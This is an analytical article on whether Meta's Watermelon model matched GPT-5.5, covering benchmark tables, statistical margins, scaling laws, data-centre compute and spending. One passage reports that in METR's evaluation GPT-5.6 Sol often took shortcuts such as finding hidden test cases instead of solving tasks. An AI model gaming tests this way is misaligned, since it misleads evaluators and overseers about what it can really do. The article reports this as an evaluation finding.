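OpenAI obtained all the GPT scores below at the "xhigh" effort setting. The table includes GPT-5.4 because that was the OpenAI model Meta compared with Muse Spark in April.

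| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 (%) | GPT-5.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fix reported faults in real software | 58.6 | 57.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Finish multi-step jobs by typing commands | 82.7 | 75.1 |
| Expert-SWE (private to OpenAI) | Do programming jobs that would take a person about 20 hours | 73.1 | 68.5 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operate a desktop computer | 78.7 | 75.0 |
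| GDPval | Produce work that equals or beats a professional's | 84.9 | 83.0 |
| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts on the web | 84.4 | 82.7 |
| Toolathlon | Carry out long jobs across many programs | 55.6 | 54.6 |
| CyberGym | Reproduce known security flaws in real software | 81.8 | 79.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer doctoral-level science questions | 93.6 | 92.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Answer very difficult academic questions | 41.4 | 39.8 |
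| GeneBench | Analyse ambiguous or faulty genetics data | 25.0 | 19.0 |
| MMMU Pro, without tools | Answer university-level questions about images | 81.2 | 81.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Work out the rule behind a visual puzzle | 85.0 | 73.3 |
| FrontierMath, tiers 1–3 | Solve advanced mathematics problems | 51.7 | 47.6 |
| FrontierMath, tier 4 | Solve the hardest problems in the set | 35.4 | 27.1 |

In SWE-Bench Pro, a model receives the files of a real program and a description of a fault, such as a calendar that skips 29 February. The model edits the files and gets the point only if the edited program passes a set of automated checks.

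GPT-5.5 scored only 0.9 points higher than GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro and 0.8 higher on GPQA Diamond, and no higher on MMMU Pro. A model that matched GPT-5.5 on these tests would therefore be little better at them than GPT-5.4, which OpenAI was selling in March. Matching it would be much harder on ARC-AGI-2, where GPT-5.5 gained 11.7 points over GPT-5.4, and on tier 4 of FrontierMath, where it gained 8.3.

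OpenAI also sells GPT-5.5 Pro, which its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes as the same underlying model in a setting that uses parallel computation when it answers. Pro scored 90.1% on BrowseComp and 39.6% on tier 4 of FrontierMath, about five points above the standard version on each. Most people would take "GPT-5.5" to mean the standard version, but a company that tests its own model in a parallel mode ought to compare it with Pro.

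### How far behind Muse Spark was

Meta released Muse Spark two weeks before GPT-5.5, so its April tables don't include GPT-5.5. A week after the town hall, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gave scores for GPT-5.5 and the original Muse Spark on the same science and security tests. The table below combines some of those scores with three of Muse Spark's April scores. Fortune reported the GPQA Diamond score, and the MMMU Pro and ARC-AGI-2 scores come from a guide by the software company Lushbinary.

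| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 (%) | Muse Spark (%) | Muse Spark's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Answer questions about laboratory procedures | 78.2 | 87.3 | 9.1 ahead |
| WMDP-Chem | Answer multiple-choice chemistry questions | 85.5 | 85.6 | 0.1 ahead |
| MMMU Pro | Answer questions about images | 81.2 | 80.5 | 0.7 behind |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Answer practical virology questions | 52.1 | 49.7 | 2.4 behind |
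| GPQA Diamond | Answer doctoral-level science questions | 93.6 | 89.5 | 4.1 behind |
| CyScenarioBench | Work through a long security scenario | 26.0 | 0.0 | 26.0 behind |
| BioDesign Tools | Use specialist biology software | 67.4 | 39.2 | 28.2 behind |
| Cybench | Break into practice systems | 100.0 | 65.4 | 34.6 behind |
| CyberGym | Reproduce known security flaws | 81.8 | 43.5 | 38.3 behind |
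| ARC-AGI-2 | Work out the rule behind a visual puzzle | 85.0 | 42.5 | 42.5 behind |

Muse Spark was close to or ahead of GPT-5.5 at answering questions, but usually far behind on long tasks that required tools. One exception was an agent test in Meta's report that involves designing DNA fragments, where Muse Spark scored 96.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 92.2%.

The large lead on ProtocolQA may be overstated, because Meta ran its rivals' models itself and might not have got their best performance. The CyberGym figure for GPT-5.5 is identical to the one OpenAI published, so Meta probably copied it. The two models may therefore have been tested under different conditions, though that is unlikely to account for a 38-point gap.

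An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The model has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Meta used the 120 public puzzles and allowed two attempts at each, according to its *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, so 42.5% is 51 puzzles. OpenAI's 85.0% comes from a different, "verified" set. This probably affects the comparison little, since GPT-5.4 has 76.1% in Lushbinary's table of April scores and 73.3% in OpenAI's.

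The most surprising results are on Humanity's Last Exam, one of the best-known tests in the field. Muse Spark scored 50.2% in contemplating mode, against 43.9% for GPT-5.4 Pro, according to Lushbinary. These appear to be scores without tools, because OpenAI reports 42.7% for GPT-5.4 Pro without tools and 58.7% with them. GPT-5.5 Pro, the parallel version of GPT-5.5, scored 43.1% without tools and 57.2% with them. Meta's better-known figure of 58% for Muse Spark is presumably its score with tools. So by Meta's own measurements, its previous model had matched or beaten GPT-5.5 Pro on this test before Watermelon was ready.

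### Health and images

Muse Spark's advantage in health is harder to measure, because Meta and OpenAI reported different scores for GPT-5.4 on the same test. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 difficult questions about health, and a second model marks each answer against a list of criteria. Meta reported 42.8% for Muse Spark and 40.1% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's system card lists 30.3% for GPT-5.4 and 33.8% for GPT-5.5.

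Muse Spark's 42.8% and GPT-5.5's 33.8% are not directly comparable, because Meta's and OpenAI's scores for the same model, GPT-5.4, differ by almost ten points. OpenAI had changed its version of the test and recalculated its older models' scores, which may explain much of this difference. GPT-5.5 scored 3.5 points higher than GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's tests. Adding that to Meta's 40.1% for GPT-5.4 gives a fairer estimate of about 43.6% for GPT-5.5, roughly level with Muse Spark.

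Longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria, so OpenAI also publishes adjusted scores, which deduct 3.92 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.5's answers averaged 2,289 characters, so it loses about 2.3 points (289 / 500 × 3.92), dropping from 33.8% to 31.5%. The older GPT-5.1 averaged 4,049 characters and dropped from 41.4% to 25.4%. Meta describes no such adjustment, so long answers may have raised Muse Spark's score.

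Muse Spark also read charts better than GPT-5.4 in April. It may also read them better than GPT-5.5, since GPT-5.5 did no better than GPT-5.4 on MMMU Pro. But on ZeroBench, a set of 100 very hard questions about images, Lushbinary reports that Muse Spark scored 33.0% and GPT-5.4 scored 41.0%.

### Coding and long tasks

Programming was a bigger problem. In April Meta admitted to gaps in coding and "long-horizon agentic systems", meaning agents that carry out long tasks. Muse Spark was ten points behind GPT-5.4 on Artificial Analysis's coding index. GPT-5.5 then beat GPT-5.4 on all three coding tests OpenAI published, so Watermelon probably had more than ten points to make up.

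Matching GPT-5.5 rather than GPT-5.4 requires more improvement on some kinds of programming than on others. GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, but 7.6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 4.6 points higher on Expert-SWE, which has the longest tasks. Meta could not have run Expert-SWE, because OpenAI keeps it private.

Matching a stronger model is hard on long tasks because small errors accumulate. As a rough illustration, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 50-step job without a mistake about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 97% per step, that falls to about 22%. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the effect is usually milder. Still, two models that look almost equal on single questions can perform very differently on a job that takes hours.

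### How the choice of tests could decide the claim

If Wang had presented Muse Spark instead of Watermelon to his staff in May, the choice of tests would have determined whether it seemed to match GPT-5.5. Its scores on Humanity's Last Exam, MMMU Pro and HealthBench Hard had caught up with GPT-5.5's, but its scores on ARC-AGI-2, CyberGym and Terminal-Bench were still a long way behind. People outside Meta follow all six tests.

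The July claim could therefore have been true even if Watermelon had been no better than Muse Spark. Wang probably meant more than that, since he was presenting Watermelon as a step forward that used ten times as much compute, and many of his listeners knew Muse Spark's scores. His claim most naturally means that Watermelon had caught up with GPT-5.5 on at least some tests where Muse Spark trailed. That would have required about eight more correct answers than Muse Spark gave on GPQA Diamond, or twice as many solved puzzles on ARC-AGI-2.

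The score Watermelon would have to match can also vary within a single test. Models take Terminal-Bench through a harness, a program that passes their commands to a computer and returns the results, and a better harness can raise the score. On the newer version of the test, Terminal-Bench 2.1, R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) puts GPT-5.5 at about 81% to 83% with the harness that Anthropic used. Its chart also lists a score of 88.0% for GPT-5.5 and attributes it to OpenAI. That number is probably a mistake, since SiliconANGLE and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* both give 88% as the score of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. If so, relying on the chart would set the target for Watermelon five to seven points too high.

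Meta's published methods give some reason to think it didn't understate GPT-5.5's performance. In April it ran every model at its highest effort setting. For coding and agent tests it used its rivals' self-reported scores where they existed, and for other tests it used the higher of the rival's reported score and Meta's own measurement. If Meta's staff followed these rules in July, they compared Watermelon with GPT-5.5 at its best. But Meta wrote the rules for tables it meant to publish, and nobody has reported whether it applied them to an unfinished model. The rules also don't restrict which benchmarks an executive can cite in a speech.

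### How large a difference chance can produce

On a test with 500 tasks, a score of 60% has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. Chance affects both scores when two models are tested separately, so the difference between them has a larger standard error of 2.2 × √2, or about 3.1 points. Statisticians usually allow about two standard errors either way, so two equally good models could differ by up to about 6 points by chance.

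The same calculation for real benchmarks, using the number of tasks in each and GPT-5.5's score, gives these margins:

| Benchmark | Tasks | GPT-5.5 (%) | Difference that chance could explain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | about 82 | 11 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 93.6 | 5 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 361 | 78.7 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 58.6 | 5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 41.4 | 3 |

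On SWE-Bench Pro, any score between about 54% and 64% would have put Watermelon within the margin. By this standard, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 54.2%, barely counts as level with GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 4.7, at 64.3%, is slightly above the range. Muse Spark scored 4.1 points lower than GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond, which is also within the margin, so one can't conclude from the totals alone that it was worse at those questions.

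These margins are somewhat too wide for tests that developers run many times. Meta, for example, averaged 15 attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repetition reduces the effect of luck in a model's individual attempts, but not the effect of luck in which tasks the test's writers chose, which remains considerable with only 89 tasks.

A much better method is to compare the models task by task. Both models usually solve the easy tasks and fail the hardest ones, so those tasks reveal nothing about which model is better. Only the tasks on which they disagree matter. Here is an invented result for 500 tasks:

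| | Watermelon succeeds | Watermelon fails |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 succeeds | 270 | 40 |
| GPT-5.5 fails | 20 | 170 |

GPT-5.5 solves 310 tasks (62%) and Watermelon solves 290 (58%). Based on those totals alone, the 4-point difference is within the 6-point margin, and Meta could say the models were level. But the models disagree on 60 tasks, and GPT-5.5 wins 40 of them. If they were equally good, each would be expected to win about 30. Calculated from the disagreements, the standard error of the difference is roughly √60, or 7.7 tasks, which is 1.5 points. This reduces the margin from 6 points to 3, so GPT-5.5's 4-point lead is probably real.

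To compare the models task by task, Meta would have had to run GPT-5.5 itself and record its result on each task, because OpenAI's release page gives only totals. If Wang's staff only compared Watermelon's scores with OpenAI's published ones, the comparison had a wider margin of error.

A difference within the margin may only mean that the test was too small to separate the two models, so it doesn't prove they are equal. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a model that was really 8 points worse than GPT-5.5 would often land within the 11-point margin, and its developer could call that parity. It is better to report the range of differences that fit the data, which in the invented example is a GPT-5.5 lead of between 1 and 7 points.

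### GPT-5.6

When Wang spoke, OpenAI was already previewing a stronger model, GPT-5.6. It comes in three versions: Sol (the most capable), Terra (mid-priced) and Luna (the fastest and cheapest). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price ($15 per million output tokens instead of $30). If Watermelon was exactly as good as GPT-5.5, it therefore matched the model that OpenAI was about to sell as its middle option.

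OpenAI planned a general release of GPT-5.6 within weeks. It objected to the government restricting the preview and argued that such control should not become the long-term default. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, OpenAI did not name the 20 or so organisations that could use the models. Unless Meta was one of them, it could not have run GPT-5.6 on its own tests, so GPT-5.5 was a reasonable comparison for Wang to choose, as long as nobody took it for OpenAI's best model.

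Several of Sol's scores were public by early July:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.8 | about 81 to 83 |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length | 60.5 | 51.8 |
| HealthBench Hard, adjusted for length | 33.1 | 31.5 |
| World-Class Bio | 68.3 | 59.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 64.6 | 58.6 |

Sol scored 91.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in its "ultra" mode, which divides a job among several agents. OpenAI called this a new state of the art. Without ultra mode, Sol led Claude Mythos 5 by 0.8 points, which is less than one of the benchmark's 89 tasks.

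The World-Class Bio scores come from SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested a version of Sol without its safety restrictions. Another nonprofit, METR, tried to measure how long a task Sol could complete on its own, but Sol often took shortcuts, such as finding hidden test cases, instead of solving the problem. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if it counted those shortcuts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

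The health scores affect how much Muse Spark's best result means. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) argues that the original HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling", where differences between the best models are mostly random, and recommends HealthBench Professional instead. OpenAI had an interest in playing down a test on which Meta had beaten it, but its scores fit the argument, since Sol improved on GPT-5.5 by 8.7 points on HealthBench Professional and by only 1.6 on HealthBench Hard. If OpenAI is right, matching GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Hard was a fairly small achievement, and HealthBench Professional would have been a better test of whether Watermelon had caught up.

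Willison reports the SWE-Bench Pro score, which OpenAI published a week after the town hall. Sol's 6-point lead over GPT-5.5 is slightly more than chance would normally produce on 731 tasks. A model that had only just matched GPT-5.5 at fixing software would probably have been behind OpenAI's best model by the time Wang announced it.

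## What tenfold compute and heavy spending could predict

Apart from the comparison with GPT-5.5, the only technical detail about Watermelon in the July reports is that it used about ten times as much compute as Avocado. More compute usually makes a better model, so this is indirect evidence for Wang's claim, but it is hard to weigh without knowing how much compute Avocado used. Meta called Avocado small by design, and ten times a small amount may still be less than OpenAI used for GPT-5.5. For instance, if GPT-5.5 used thirty times as much compute as Avocado, Watermelon used only a third as much as GPT-5.5.

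### What the factor of ten could refer to

Wang's reported remark doesn't separate pretraining from reinforcement learning. If Avocado had used 90 units of compute for pretraining and 10 for reinforcement learning, Meta could have reached 1,000 by multiplying both by ten, or by keeping pretraining at 90 and using 910 for reinforcement learning, 91 times as much. Extra pretraining would probably have given Watermelon broader knowledge, while extra reinforcement learning would have made it better at the kinds of task it practised. In October Meta said that the Wonder models build on its earlier work in both phases, but it didn't say how compute was divided between them.

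Watermelon was still in training, so Wang may have meant the compute planned for the whole run, not what Meta had used by 2 July. If so, a checkpoint from halfway through would have had about five times Avocado's compute.

Stenlund writes that Meta was training Watermelon with about ten times greater computing capacity. Capacity is how much calculation the chips can do per second, while compute is capacity multiplied by time, so ten times as many chips running for a third as long would do only 3.3 times as much calculation. He was probably just paraphrasing the quoted sentence loosely. "An order of magnitude" is also a round figure, and few listeners would have objected if the real factor was seven or fifteen.

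### How loss falls as compute grows

Researchers predict the effect of extra compute with scaling laws, which are formulas they fit to the results of training many models of different sizes. The formulas predict loss, a measure of how badly a model guesses the next token in text it hasn't seen. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 50%, its loss on that token is −ln(0.5), or 0.69. At 80% the loss is 0.22, and at 100% it is zero. A model's overall loss is the average over many tokens.

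A common form of the law is:

L(C) = E + a · C⁻ᵇ

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and b are fitted constants. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because nobody can always predict the next word a person will write. The remainder, a · C⁻ᵇ, is the reducible loss.

Multiplying the compute C by ten multiplies the reducible loss by 10⁻ᵇ. With an exponent b of 0.05, this factor is about 0.89, so ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 11%. Five times the compute would cut it by about 8%. Halving the reducible loss would take about a million times the compute (2²⁰).

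The exponent of 0.05 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI. They fitted their curve without the floor E, so in their version the 11% reduction applies to the whole loss. Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, found that developers had been training models that were too large on too little text. It recommended increasing model size and training text in equal proportion, so ten times the compute would train a model about 3.2 times as large on about 3.2 times as much text. Their test model, Chinchilla, outperformed a model four times its size that had used the same compute.

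Hoffmann and colleagues' formula has a floor of 1.69 and implies an exponent of about 0.15 for a developer who divides compute well between model size and data. With that exponent, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss, which is the part above the floor. That part is small, so the total loss falls much less. For Chinchilla, the formula gives a total loss of about 1.94, which ten times the compute would bring down to about 1.86. That is a fall of 4%, compared with the 11% given earlier. Neither team worked with anything like Meta's 2026 data or methods, so these figures give only a rough idea of what Meta could have expected.

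### Why a lower loss doesn't determine a benchmark score

Loss is an average over all the text a model predicts, including commas and stock phrases, while a benchmark tests a few skills. Some of the improvement in loss might come from better predictions of Finnish news, which wouldn't help the model fix a Python program.

Training after pretraining can also raise scores substantially. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*, Llama 4 Maverick scored 18 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and Muse Spark scored 52. Better pretraining explains part of that jump, but Meta also trained Muse Spark, unlike Maverick, to reason before answering.

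Even a uniform improvement would move some scores much more than others. Imagine that the extra compute tripled the odds of success on every test. A model that succeeds 50% of the time has odds of 1 to 1, so tripling them gives 3 to 1, or 75%. A model at 90% has odds of 9 to 1, and 27 to 1 is only about 96%. Applied to Muse Spark's scores, this invented rule gives:

| Test | Muse Spark (%) | With the odds tripled (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) |
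|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 89.5 | 96.2 | 93.6 |
| MMMU Pro | 80.5 | 92.5 | 81.2 |
| BioDesign Tools | 39.2 | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| CyberGym | 43.5 | 69.8 | 81.8 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 42.5 | 68.9 | 85.0 |

The imagined Watermelon beats GPT-5.5 at answering science questions, roughly equals it at using biology software, and is still far behind on security flaws and visual puzzles. The real improvement surely varied more from test to test. If Meta spent most of the new compute training the model on long tasks with tools, the CyberGym score could have risen much more than imagined here and the MMMU Pro score much less.

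### Meta's scaling results for Muse Spark

Meta says it can match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute, but that doesn't show how much compute Muse Spark used. If Maverick took 100 units, the new methods would reach the same level with fewer than 10, but Meta could have used 20 units to train Muse Spark, or 200.

Meta also wrote in April that Muse Spark was significantly more efficient than "the leading base models available for comparison" (a base model is one that has only been through pretraining). Those models cannot have included GPT-5.5, which was not out yet.

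The results for reinforcement learning are probably more relevant to Watermelon. Meta reported that Muse Spark's success rate on its training tasks rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. On such a line, if going from 100 steps to 1,000 raises the success rate from 40% to 50%, going to 10,000 raises it to 60%. Meta also found smooth gains on tasks it had kept out of training. Large reinforcement learning runs often become unstable, and a company that multiplies its compute by ten can waste most of it. Meta's results gave it some evidence that its methods would avoid this, but only at Muse Spark's scale.

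The tenfold increase also fits the "scaling ladder" of ever larger models that Meta announced in April, as Fortune reported. Wang wrote at the time that "bigger models are already in development", according to The Decoder.

Meta could have improved Watermelon's scores without extra training by letting it reason for longer. Muse Spark produced 58 million tokens completing the Artificial Analysis index, while GPT-5.4 produced 120 million. Meta had penalised long reasoning in training to keep the model cheap to run. Relaxing that penalty might have closed some of the five-point gap between the two models.

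### Prometheus, where Meta trained the Wonder models

Meta says it trained both Wonder models at Prometheus, its "gigawatt-scale" data centre in New Albany, Ohio. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), Meta's own account of the site, describes it as the infrastructure that made the Muse models possible.

Prometheus was well short of a gigawatt when Wang spoke. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Meta Prometheus* (2026) that the site's IT power (electricity for computing equipment, excluding cooling) was 368 megawatts from January until the summer. The estimate rises to 471 megawatts at the end of August and passes 1,000 only in July 2028. In early July 2026, the site had the computing power of about 419,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit.

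Epoch AI bases its estimates on satellite images, regulatory filings and, for August, infrared drone video that showed heat from the roof vents of four tents full of chips. These estimates can change a good deal. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records an April cut in the estimate for the finished site, from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents, after an industry expert said several of the buildings had other uses.

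Kan and colleagues count 27 data centres at the site on six campuses, one of which is at least 75 kilometres from the others. A signal takes at least 500 microseconds to cross 100 kilometres of fibre, compared with 1 to 10 microseconds within one part of the network. Chips pretraining a model together must exchange results constantly, so the analysts expect Meta to keep pretraining in one region and spread reinforcement learning more widely. Watermelon's pretraining therefore probably used only part of the site.

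### Whether Meta could have spent the compute by July

Nobody outside Meta seems to have published an estimate of the compute behind Muse Spark or Watermelon. A rough calculation is still possible, with some guesswork about Avocado:

1. NVIDIA's *Scale Agentic Coding Workflows with Meta’s Muse Spark Open* (2026) describes a related model that Meta released in October. It has 816 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, but uses only 42 billion of them for any one token. The original Muse Spark may have been a different size, so 42 billion is a guess.
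2. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. If Avocado saw 30 trillion tokens, another guess, it needed 6 × 42 billion × 30 trillion, or about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Watermelon would need 7.6 × 10²⁵.
3. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for a chip equivalent to the H100, and assume that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of the peak. At 25%, 419,000 such chips do about 9 × 10²⁴ operations a day.
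4. The whole site would therefore finish Watermelon in between eight and nine days, and a quarter of the site would take about 34 days.

Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, and Avocado may have needed several times more compute than this. But Meta had about five months between the end of Avocado's pretraining, in early February, and the town hall. Meta almost certainly had enough hardware, and Wang's tenfold figure is believable.

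Meta also had enough compute for training runs on the scale of some of OpenAI's earlier ones. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Prometheus as it stood in July 2026 could have done the same work in roughly 9 to 39 days. GPT-5.5 may have taken far more compute than GPT-4.5, so this comparison doesn't show whether Watermelon had as much as GPT-5.5.

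In April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Prometheus even had more power than OpenAI's best-known site, Stargate Abilene in Texas. According to the *Changelog*, a post by Oracle implied that only 200 megawatts were running at Abilene. However, OpenAI had other places to train, and Abilene soon overtook Prometheus. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Abilene at about 824 megawatts in November, when Epoch AI expected Prometheus to reach 676.

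### What Meta paid for people

The $14.3 billion Scale AI deal brought in Wang as well as the best people from Scale's safety and evaluation laboratory, according to Kan and colleagues. Large technology companies had made several such deals by then. Goldman (2025) explains in *Meta’s ‘superintelligence’ effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble* that these deals let a buyer hire a start-up's key people without acquiring the company, which makes the deals harder for competition regulators to block.

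Goldman also reported that Meta had offered dozens of researchers pay packages of seven to nine figures. SemiAnalysis put the typical offer at $200 million over four years, about a hundred times what the researchers' peers earned, and wrote that some leading people at OpenAI had turned down $1 billion. By the end of June 2025, Meta had reportedly hired at least 14 researchers, most of them from OpenAI.

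People who know which methods worked at OpenAI could have saved Meta a lot of compute. Most of a laboratory's spending on research compute goes to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models accounted for only 9.6% of such spending at OpenAI in 2024. A company that is catching up should be able to skip some experiments and put a larger share into the final run. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax but only 12.3% at Z.ai, both Chinese companies, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

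### How much of the capital spending could bear on Watermelon

By the time Wang spoke, Meta had raised its 2026 capital spending forecast from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion, as Stenlund reported. Gerut (2026) reports in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that the company raised the lower end to $130 billion on 29 July and to $135 billion in October. She also quotes an S&P Global analyst who put Wall Street's average forecast at about $140 billion, almost double what Meta spent in 2025.

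Most of this money came too late to affect the July checkpoint. The capital spending figures in Meta's second-quarter results (Meta, 2026) add up to $50.9 billion for the first half of the year, between 35% and 41% of the forecast that stood in early July. Some of the $50.9 billion presumably went on sites still under construction, such as Hyperion in Louisiana. Meta also needs much of its computing equipment to choose posts and advertisements for its users.

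Watermelon probably accounted for a few per cent of the $135 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the part of Prometheus running in early July cost $13.9 billion to build. If the equipment lasts five years on average, that is about $2.8 billion a year, or $700 million a quarter. A final training run on half the site for three months would have used up about $350 million worth of equipment. Adding experiments and abandoned models, in the proportions Denain and Wu found, raises the total to between $1.5 billion and $3.6 billion, or 1% to 3% of the $135 billion. If Watermelon had taken the entire site for six months, the highest estimate would be about $14.5 billion, or roughly a tenth. These figures exclude electricity and salaries.

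Even a few per cent of Meta's budget buys a very large training run, so the spending makes parity more plausible. Kan and colleagues calculated that Meta Superintelligence Labs would have about as much training compute as OpenAI or Anthropic through 2026 and 2027, counting only the large sites they assigned to it. They thought Chinese laboratories had too little compute to reach the frontier. Meta had enough to match a model that OpenAI had released in April.

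But other companies with plenty of compute had fallen behind. Kan and colleagues counted Google among them, and reported that SpaceX's AI division was selling $26 billion worth of computing a year to its competitors Anthropic and Google. Meta also had plenty of money when it trained Llama 4.

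## Meta's own published results

Before releasing Watermelon in October, Meta published scores for several updates of Muse Spark, a different model. Its October results compare Watermelon with newer rivals but not with GPT-5.5. Meta's published results are therefore only indirect evidence about Wang's claim.

### The Muse Spark updates

*Meta Muse Spark 1.3 Multimodal Reasoning Evaluation Guide* (Laurent, 2026) dates Muse Spark 1.1 to 9 July, 1.2 to 5 August and 1.3 to 2 September. All three belong to the family that began with Avocado. Fortune reported that when Meta released version 1.1, Zuckerberg said the company was focusing on strong models "at very low cost". Watermelon was more expensive, with ten times Avocado's compute.

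Version 1.3 is the easiest to mistake for evidence about Watermelon, because Meta reported a very good score for it. According to the software company Vellum, version 1.3 solved 75.4% of the 113 programming tasks in DeepSWE 1.1 at its maximum effort setting. OpenAI reported 74.1% for its new GPT-6 Astra the same week, a difference of one or two tasks. Two other models scored about 74% on the test's public leaderboard, with overlapping margins of error.

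In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) complains that developers publish benchmark scores with very little information about the harness, the prompts or how they sampled the model's answers, so two scores on the same test may not be comparable. He rejects the conclusion that Muse Spark 1.3 was the best programming agent in the world, although its published scores were ahead of GPT-6's and far ahead of those of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

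### The release of Watermelon

On 12 October Meta released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Fried reports that Meta had code-named them Watermelon. She interviewed Wang for the article, so the identification is well sourced. Wang told her the models were "true frontier models, competitive with the best models in the world".

The July reports described one model, but in October there were two, and it is unclear whether the checkpoint Wang talked about became Muse Wonder, Muse Wonder Full or both. This matters because the two differ in capability and in who can use them. Developers can pay for Muse Wonder by the token through Meta's API, at $20 per million output tokens. Muse Wonder Full is available only in Muse Code, Meta's programming tool, to people who pay at least $50 a month, according to *Meta, Muse Wonder 출시* (박정환, 2026), a Korean developers' forum article that checks Meta's announcement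 against its model card and documentation.

### What the October results contain

Meta published 14 rows of results. By 박정환's count, nine cover personal and workplace agents, four cover programming, and one is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Meta compared its two versions with three rivals: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These three rows give an idea of the margins:

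| Test | What it measures | Higher of the two Wonder scores | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Programming jobs | 79.0 | 74 |
| MemoryBench | Long-term memory | 85.6 | 81.5 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Composite of several benchmarks | 56 | 58 |

The five-point lead on DeepSWE amounts to five or six of its 113 tasks. By the same calculation as for the benchmarks above, chance could produce a difference of about 11 points between two equally good models. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 nevertheless treats the lead as large in *Meta发布Muse Wonder后实测翻车* (2026).

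On MemoryBench, Meta's internal test, the cheaper version scored 85.6, about the same as the more capable version's 85.5. GPT-6 Astra scored 81.4 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 79.0, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Meta's Chart Has Muse Wonder 4.1 Points Ahead on Its Own Benchmark* (2026), an article from an automated publication. The model card does not give the number of questions, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error for the four-point lead over GPT-6 Astra.

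Meta also reported 57.5% on SWE-Marathon, which tests work on long software projects. The test's official leaderboard lists Muse Wonder Full at 53.1%, which is still first place but only 1.8 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5. Meta's comparison left out that cheaper Anthropic model, the closest competitor on this test.

Muse Wonder or Muse Wonder Full came first in seven of the 14 rows, and Claude Opus 5.5 came first in six, including the Artificial Analysis index. The Stochastic Parrot counts eight wins and six losses for Muse Wonder Full against Opus 5.5. The six losses must be the rows that Opus 5.5 led, so in the one remaining row Muse Wonder Full beat Opus 5.5 but finished behind GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. The ordinary Muse Wonder won five rows against Opus 5.5 and lost nine.

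Meta took first place in seven of the 14 rows, but that total is less impressive because it had two of the five entries. If all five models had been equally good, Meta's two would have come first by luck alone in about 5.6 rows on average (14 × 2/5). Muse Wonder on its own beat all three rivals in four rows, and an equally good model would do that in about 3.5 on average (14 × 1/4). These counts suggest that the model belongs in the same group as its rivals, which is roughly what Wang told Axios, but they don't support the stronger claim that Meta had taken the lead.

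Meta's announcement uses "state-of-the-art" freely, which 박정환 contrasts with results in which Meta and Anthropic share the first places. LeMagIT's *Muse Wonder et Wonder Full* (2026) puts the new models level with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on paper, and below Opus 5.5. Still, Meta compared its models with strong competitors and published the results where they lost. Some of the results may not be self-reported. Artificial Analysis produces the Intelligence Index and LAB-AA, a version of the software company Harvey's legal benchmark that Vals AI describes as independent. According to 虎嗅网, Meta's models led both GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 on LAB-AA.

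### Comparing Muse Wonder with GPT-5.5

Meta had an innocent reason to leave out GPT-5.5. OpenAI had released two newer generations by October, so a comparison with a model from April would have looked like choosing a weak competitor.

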